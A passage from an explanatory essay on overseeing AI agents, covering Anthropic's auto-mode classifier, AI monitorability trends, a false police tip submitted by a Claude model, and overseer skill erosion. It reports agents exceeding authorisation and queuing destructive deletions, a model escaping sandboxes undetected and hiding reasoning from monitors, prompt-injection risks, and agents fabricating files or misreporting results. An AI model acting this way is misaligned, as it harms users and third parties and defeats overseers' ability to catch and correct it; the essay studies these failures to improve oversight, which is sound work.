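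Centralising this check therefore removes much less protection than the phrase "human approval" implies. But the experiment leaves out an important advantage, which is that users know their own projects. Testers in an artificial project could recognise a destructive command, but they could not know, as a real user might, that a particular branch held a colleague's unfinished work.

The classifier's errors on real commands suggest that this knowledge matters. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily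 agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The user can answer this kind of question better than any central team. A request such as "Do you want to delete these six branches from the shared server?" would let the user apply what they know, whereas a line of code with an "approve" button makes them work out its consequences first. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

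Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less, so independent comments are useful. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. Willison also wants more independent confirmation that auto mode resists instructions hidden in web pages or files. An attacker could disguise a harmful program as a routine project setup step, which a classifier might have no reason to block.

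Anthropic's data from real use are also favourable to auto mode but harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

### Central monitors are losing some of their evidence

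A central monitor can examine an agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down while working, or both. Monitoring can trigger an automatic safeguard or a review by a person. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many of the monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

OpenAI tests its internal agent monitoring system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current activity. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found weaknesses in the version OpenAI used in July 2026, including gaps in coverage.

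Even with full coverage, monitoring depends on models leaving evidence that monitors can interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

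*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot check reasoning the model doesn't write down. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

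In another test, models were asked to break out of simulated sandboxes, restricted environments meant to limit what an agent can reach. The monitor could see only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitors useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

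Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. The check is therefore more independent and works even if the agent hides its reasoning. But AISI's sandbox test suggests that a monitor that relies on actions alone may miss more as models become more capable.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

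In July 2026, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The spam label probably kept the tip from misleading a police investigation, but Anthropic did not learn from it that one of its models had acted on a real website. Similarly, a packer who takes a larger box without recording why fixes one order but leaves the error in the catalogue.

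Some central systems try to learn from people's reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search users' responses to an AI for signs of misbehaviour that the central team did not know to look for. This method depends on users noticing that something is wrong. It would probably not have found the Philadelphia tip, because the people who received it were not talking to the model.

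People outside an organisation therefore need their own way to report an agent. If an agent's messages named the company running it and gave a contact address, a recipient could report a mistake in a minute or two. The company could also search its records for every form its agents had submitted to outside websites, without waiting for a complaint.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

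In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents. They add that relying on AI can weaken the critical thinking an overseer needs, and summarise the result as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate AI using people's approval. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training may favour agents that produce smooth summaries over agents that make their weaknesses easy to find. The summaries then make it harder for users to check the next piece of work. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval becomes a poor measure of whether the work is correct.

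The evidence is strongest for a short-term loss of attention, which Anthropic's experiment measured within single sessions. For long-term loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on studies of people using AI for tasks other than overseeing agents. The experiment with programmers learning a new library fits their concern that newcomers may never acquire the skill to check an agent. But no study they describe tested the same people's ability to oversee agents before and after months of doing it. The feedback loop is a reasonable hypothesis, which they call "potential".

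The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence that their judgment is not simply declining. They may be learning when an agent needs help, even if they are getting worse at writing code themselves. A central reviewer might learn this faster. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and a user's agent takes 200 actions a day, the user would see a harmful action about every 50 days. A team watching 1,000 such agents would see 20 a day, provided its monitors flagged them. The reviewers would get far more practice than individual users at recognising agents' errors, but they would not practise the work that the agents do.

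Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The data on experienced users suggest that people do adapt, but partly by approving more actions without looking. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that explanations are not enough, and the browser study supports this, since its improved display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

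The most ambitious objection is that well-designed AI will eventually make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training AI on people's preferences cannot fix the problem if people prefer confident answers to careful ones. The recent incidents with agents, including the false tip, are a good reason not to rely on this objection yet.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) classified the risks of using AI agents at work. "Capability erosion", which includes the loss of workers' skills and ability to oversee, accounted for 21.3% of imagined scenarios, not of observed harms. The researchers had an AI model generate 8,356 scenarios from descriptions of 2,078 job tasks, and told it to consider how people interact with agents. They added only 233 real cases when they built their categories. Figures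 of this kind are often quoted and could make skill loss look better documented than it is.

Workers gave a sample of the scenarios an average plausibility score of 4 out of 5. The list is therefore useful for deciding what to look for, but it cannot establish how often workers lose skills. Neither can databases of real incidents, because they record sudden failures better than gradual decline.

### Remedies, and how to test them

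Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies and recommend using several together. Some change what the agent asks:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent requests approval only for consequential steps, or presents a group of related changes for review together.
- At important moments, the software asks what evidence would change the user's mind.

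Other remedies change how organisations arrange the work. Overseers would take breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Managers would stop rewarding people for sheer volume of output, and would not ask anyone to oversee an agent whose work they benefit from approving.

This last condition rules out most users, because they want the agent to finish their task. That is a reason to have somebody else check the most consequential actions. A central reviewer has less reason to hurry, as long as the company does not judge reviewers by how quickly they clear cases.

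Breaks and rotation would probably help, but Anthropic's experiment suggests their effect would be limited, because testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking fewer, clearer questions is more promising, but it needs its own test.

The most useful proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work, as Anthropic's experiment did. A company could do this a few times a month, using commands that cannot run. It could then compare how many errors are caught by people who regularly work without AI and by people who do not, to find out whether working without AI preserves the ability to catch errors. Planting errors also shows whether a 97% approval rate is due to good agents or inattentive users. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such data to judge workers' performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without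 checking any better.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 requires companies that supply a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene or override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the system operates.

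These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them in August 2026, but in June it approved a delay. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and the justice system, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, many agents will fall outside these rules. Most count as AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that they are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that grades students' exams would probably count as high-risk, while one that tidies a programmer's files usually would not, even if it could delete a company's work. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems designed to operate largely without people.

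Where Articles 14 and 26 do apply, they allow either a user or a central team to do the checking. Requiring competence and authority addresses two of the failures in the earlier cases. Southwest's crews, for example, were competent to fly but had no authority to assign themselves to a flight. But an overseer can have both and still approve 97% of requests without reading them. A regulator would learn more by asking for the results of planted-error tests than by checking only whether a company had appointed an overseer.

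### How agents differ from pilots and packers

Three copies of one AI model may agree because they share the same flaw, whereas three packers who reject the same box have each inspected it separately. If 500 users' agents misinterpret the same kind of request and delete something by mistake, each user sees only one strange deletion and may think it was their own fault. A central monitor could detect that all 500 deletions had the same cause.

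However, a monitor built from a model similar to the agent's might share the flaw. When Anthropic described auto mode, its classifier was a Claude model that checked other Claude models. The classifier works from different information because the agent's explanations are withheld, but it may still misjudge what counts as a user's consent in the same way the agent does. A company could add a second monitor built on another developer's model and measure how many of the first monitor's misses it catches.

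Central corrections also spread faster among AI agents than among people. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An airline would have to retrain each dispatcher for a similar improvement, whereas Anthropic could update the classifier for all its users, though a mistaken update would also affect all of them.

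Automatic checks matter more when agents act quickly. In one long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of AI chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person reviewing the session the next morning would have been too late to prevent the damage. A robotaxi waiting for an answer in the middle of a junction could block an ambulance, but an office agent can usually wait safely, so a backlog of questions would often only delay its work.

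Limiting what agents can reach offers some protection even when nobody notices an error. During a cybersecurity test, AISI's own agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened control of internet access and added real-time monitoring. Willison likewise favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For example, a programmer's agent without permission to delete branches from the shared server cannot delete them, even if it misinterprets the user's request.

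Agents may also conceal their mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task substituted other sources or fabricated files. Human workers hide things too, as Amazon's pickers and managers did, but a manager can talk to other people who were there. When an agent does the work, it may also have written the main account of what happened.

Users have an advantage if they check the result instead of the agent's account of it. In the first browser study, one person asked the agent for extra items with a pizza order. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the person believed it, although the cart was open in the browser and contained only two.
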